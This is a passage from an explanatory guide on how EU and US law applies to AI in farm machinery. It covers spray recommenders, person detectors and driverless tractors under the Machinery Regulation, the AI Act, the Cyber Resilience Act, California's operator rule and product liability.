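A note by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists the EU requirements, which include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Northern Ireland still follows EU machinery law under its post-Brexit arrangements, while Great Britain has its own rules. A British sprayer maker may therefore have to meet these requirements to sell in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

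Until machinery has AI standards of its own, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lets makers use standards written for the AI Act, according to the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The regulation also lets member states permit real-world testing of high-risk AI in machines before sale, under a plan the maker agrees with the authorities.

### Can a script recommender be high-risk?

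The new regulation also clarified that a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, performance optimisation or automation doesn't otherwise qualify. A seed-rate recommender is clearly not a safety component.

It is less clear whether a spray recommender counts as a safety component. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI that chooses which areas to spray could be one because it might not account for people nearby, even though its purpose may be to save chemicals. Yield forecasting and irrigation optimisation normally don't count. Under the guidelines, an AI system supplied as a remote service can also be high-risk.

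To be high-risk, a spray recommender must still meet the second condition, third-party assessment, which an ordinary sprayer does not need. Together, the rules suggest that software for such a sprayer could be a safety component without being high-risk. Adding a person detector that uses machine learning would probably not change this, because Annex I of the Machinery Regulation would then require third-party assessment only of the detector.

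The detector's maker may face the high-risk requirements even under the narrow reading of "self-evolving". A separately sold device that detects people falls under Part B of that annex, which lets makers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Commission's draft treats such a device as high-risk if it uses AI, whichever assessment procedure the maker chooses. The law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* calls this the draft's most operationally significant clarification.

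Crop damage alone probably wouldn't make a recommender high-risk. Although the definition of a safety component mentions property as well as people, the draft excludes "purely financial loss", and the rule that brings optimisation software back into the definition refers only to health and safety.

The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the new definition became law. It plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

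### Arguments for and against moving machinery

Industry's main argument for the move is that makers would otherwise have had to assess the same machine twice. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology trade body DIGITALEUROPE, estimates the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized firm. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's recitals. An engineer can also argue that a sprayer's AI, brakes and valves should be assessed under one law because they affect one another.

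The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes the change. Writing in Social Europe, it describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the software was at fault. The AI Act has requirements for such systems, but the Machinery Regulation doesn't yet have equivalents. ETUC fears that the Commission will weaken the safeguards when it transfers them. It also argues that AI Act standards can't fill the gap, because standards can only explain how to meet legal requirements, not create them.

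ETUC points out that the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplicate work. The Commission's draft guidelines support this, as they describe how a maker could cover AI risks within its existing risk and quality management. DIGITALEUROPE's figure therefore probably overstates the lasting saving, especially because the delegated acts will bring back much of the work on data, documentation and monitoring.

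The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all products until 2 August 2028, which weakens ETUC's concern about a two-year gap. A sprayer's detector wouldn't have had to meet those rules earlier even if machinery had stayed in Section A, so the gap comes mainly from the postponement. Moving machinery out of Section A does create a risk of diluted rules, but nobody can judge that risk before the Commission publishes its text. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, likewise concludes that the effect depends on the precise content of the delegated acts.

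According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The practical course for a builder is to prepare the AI Act's documents on data, testing and human oversight now, since the machinery version has to reflect them.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act applies

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It applies alongside the Machinery Regulation, which covers cyber attacks only where they threaten safety. An attack that changes spray rates without endangering anyone may therefore fall outside the Machinery Regulation but still exploit a weakness that the Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker to fix.

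Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. They include secure default settings and security updates, normally for at least five years. Five years is short for a sprayer that may work for 20, so a buyer should ask how long updates will continue.

The treatment of the recommendation server depends on who runs it:

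- If the sprayer's maker runs the server and the sprayer would lose a function without it, the server counts as part of the product.
- If an independent company offers recommendations only through a website, the act generally doesn't cover the service.
- If that company also supplies an app that users install, the app is a product under the act.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars, which have their own cybersecurity rules, but farm tractors are not among its listed exclusions, so a tractor maker should plan to comply unless the EU adds an exemption. For high-risk AI, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

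### When a standard has legal force

ISO 18497 and ISO 25119 are voluntary. A maker may build a sprayer without following them if the technical file shows how the design meets the law.

A standard gains legal effect in the EU when it becomes a harmonised standard. A European standards body adopts it at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. Authorities must then assume that a machine that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity. Following the standard is voluntary, but a maker that doesn't follow it has to supply its own proof that the machine meets those requirements.

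The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. ISO 18497-1, for example, does not cover the pesticide application rate, so a sprayer maker would have to prove accurate dosing in some other way. Authorities can act against a machine that still presents a risk, even if it follows every standard.

Voluntary standards can have legal effect. A buyer can make ISO 25119 binding by writing it into the purchase contract, and a court may use it as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. AEF's TIM certificate carries no presumption of conformity.

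### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's pre-sale conformity assessment for farm machinery, and federal workplace law has no specific rule for driverless tractors. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has farm standards on matters such as roll-over protection and guards for moving parts. Employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them.

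Enforcement is limited on small farms because Congress bars OSHA from spending money on inspections at most farms with ten or fewer employees.

Pesticide law applies to farms of every size. Using a product inconsistently with its label is illegal, whoever or whatever calculated the rate. Running the 180 L/ha script is illegal if that rate exceeds the label's maximum dose. A script for 120 L/ha would usually be legal, because the law generally allows a lower dose unless the label forbids it. Users in the EU must also follow the label.

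Federal worker-protection rules also require the person spraying to stop while anyone else is within a set distance of the equipment, typically 25 or 100 feet depending on the method and droplet size. A driverless sprayer would need some way to detect people within that distance and stop. The detector described earlier recognises a person 10 m ahead, which would be far too short a range where the 100-foot (30 m) limit applies.

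### California's rule on driverless tractors

California has a stricter workplace rule, Section 3441(b), which requires self-propelled farm equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" (Precision Farming Dealer, *Monarch Tractor's petition for updated autonomous tractor regulations denied*). The rule dates from the 1970s and aimed to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving machines, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*.

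In December 2021, the tractor maker Monarch asked California's safety standards board to allow driverless tractors under strict conditions. Monarch argued that the existing rule was ambiguous. Cal/OSHA, the state's enforcement agency, disagreed and said the rule already covered autonomous equipment, according to the State of California's *Proposed Petition Decision*. The board rejected the petition by four votes to three in June 2022. It considered new rules "premature", The Mendocino Voice reports.

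Cal/OSHA has since dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles, and the board has set up an advisory committee, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*. A Cal/OSHA memo also allows driverless machines where no workers are in the danger zone, which in practice means empty fields. *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* dates the committee's task to November 2024 and still listed it in 2026.

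Coryell (2026), in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards*, reported at the end of August that state code still required human direction. He also describes a drawback of the rule, since organic vineyards could use autonomous machines that fight disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of spray. A rule meant to protect workers may therefore delay machines that would reduce their contact with chemicals. The argument for keeping the rule is that a person can be hurt whenever a detector fails, and vineyard crews often work close to machines.

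Our trailed sprayer is legal in California with a driver in the tractor. Under Cal/OSHA's interpretation, a remote supervisor wouldn't count as an operator at the controls, so a farm that wants to run a driverless version has to keep workers out of the danger zone. The farm should also get written confirmation from Cal/OSHA, because the agency can withdraw a memo more easily than a rule.

### Who pays when a script causes a loss

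The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person, such as a walker whose eyes were hurt by spray, can claim from the maker of defective software without proving negligence. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence, which would give the walker a way to obtain logs that the Machinery Regulation reserves for the authorities.

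A farmer whose crop dies generally can't use the directive, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. The farmer has to rely on the contract with the software company or on national negligence law. In the United States, these questions fall mostly under state law. Few, if any, reported court decisions deal with a crop lost to a computed script, so it is hard to predict who would win.

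In the cloud-shadow case, the farmer would blame the software, and the software company would probably reply that the farm manager had approved the rate. A log of what the manager could see before approving would help a court decide between them. If the spray had drifted onto a neighbour's crop, the neighbour would probably claim first from the farmer, who could then try to recover the money from the software company.

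The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so the EU has no special rules for such cases. Before using a service, a farmer should therefore check that the contract states who pays for a wrong rate, whether damages are capped, and whether approving a script shifts the loss to the farm.

### Three systems classified

The table assumes that the sprayer's maker built the person detector itself, and that the driverless tractor uses learned obstacle detection.

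| | Remote seed-rate recommender | Sprayer controller with learned person detection | Driverless tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main EU product law | None for the server; the planter is under the Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation | Regulation 167/2013 if the tractor is within its scope; otherwise the Machinery Regulation |
| Safety function | No | Yes, person detection | Yes, including obstacle detection and the boundary stop |
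| Outside assessment | None | Notified body for the detection system, if it counts as self-evolving | Approval authority under tractor law; under machinery law, as for the sprayer |
| High-risk under the AI Act | No | Yes, if the detection system needs third-party assessment | Probably, if the law that applies requires third-party assessment |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies to an installed app or a machine maker's own server; generally not to an independent website | Applies | Probably applies |
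| Main US rules | No specific approval | Pesticide label and worker-protection rules | General workplace duty; in California, an operator at the controls unless no workers are in the danger zone |
| Likeliest dispute | Contract claim for lost yield | Injury claim after a missed detection | Injury claim after a collision |

If a system's function changes, a different column may apply to it. If the seed-rate recommender also starts to set working depth, where a wrong value can injure someone, the company would have to repeat the classification from step 4.
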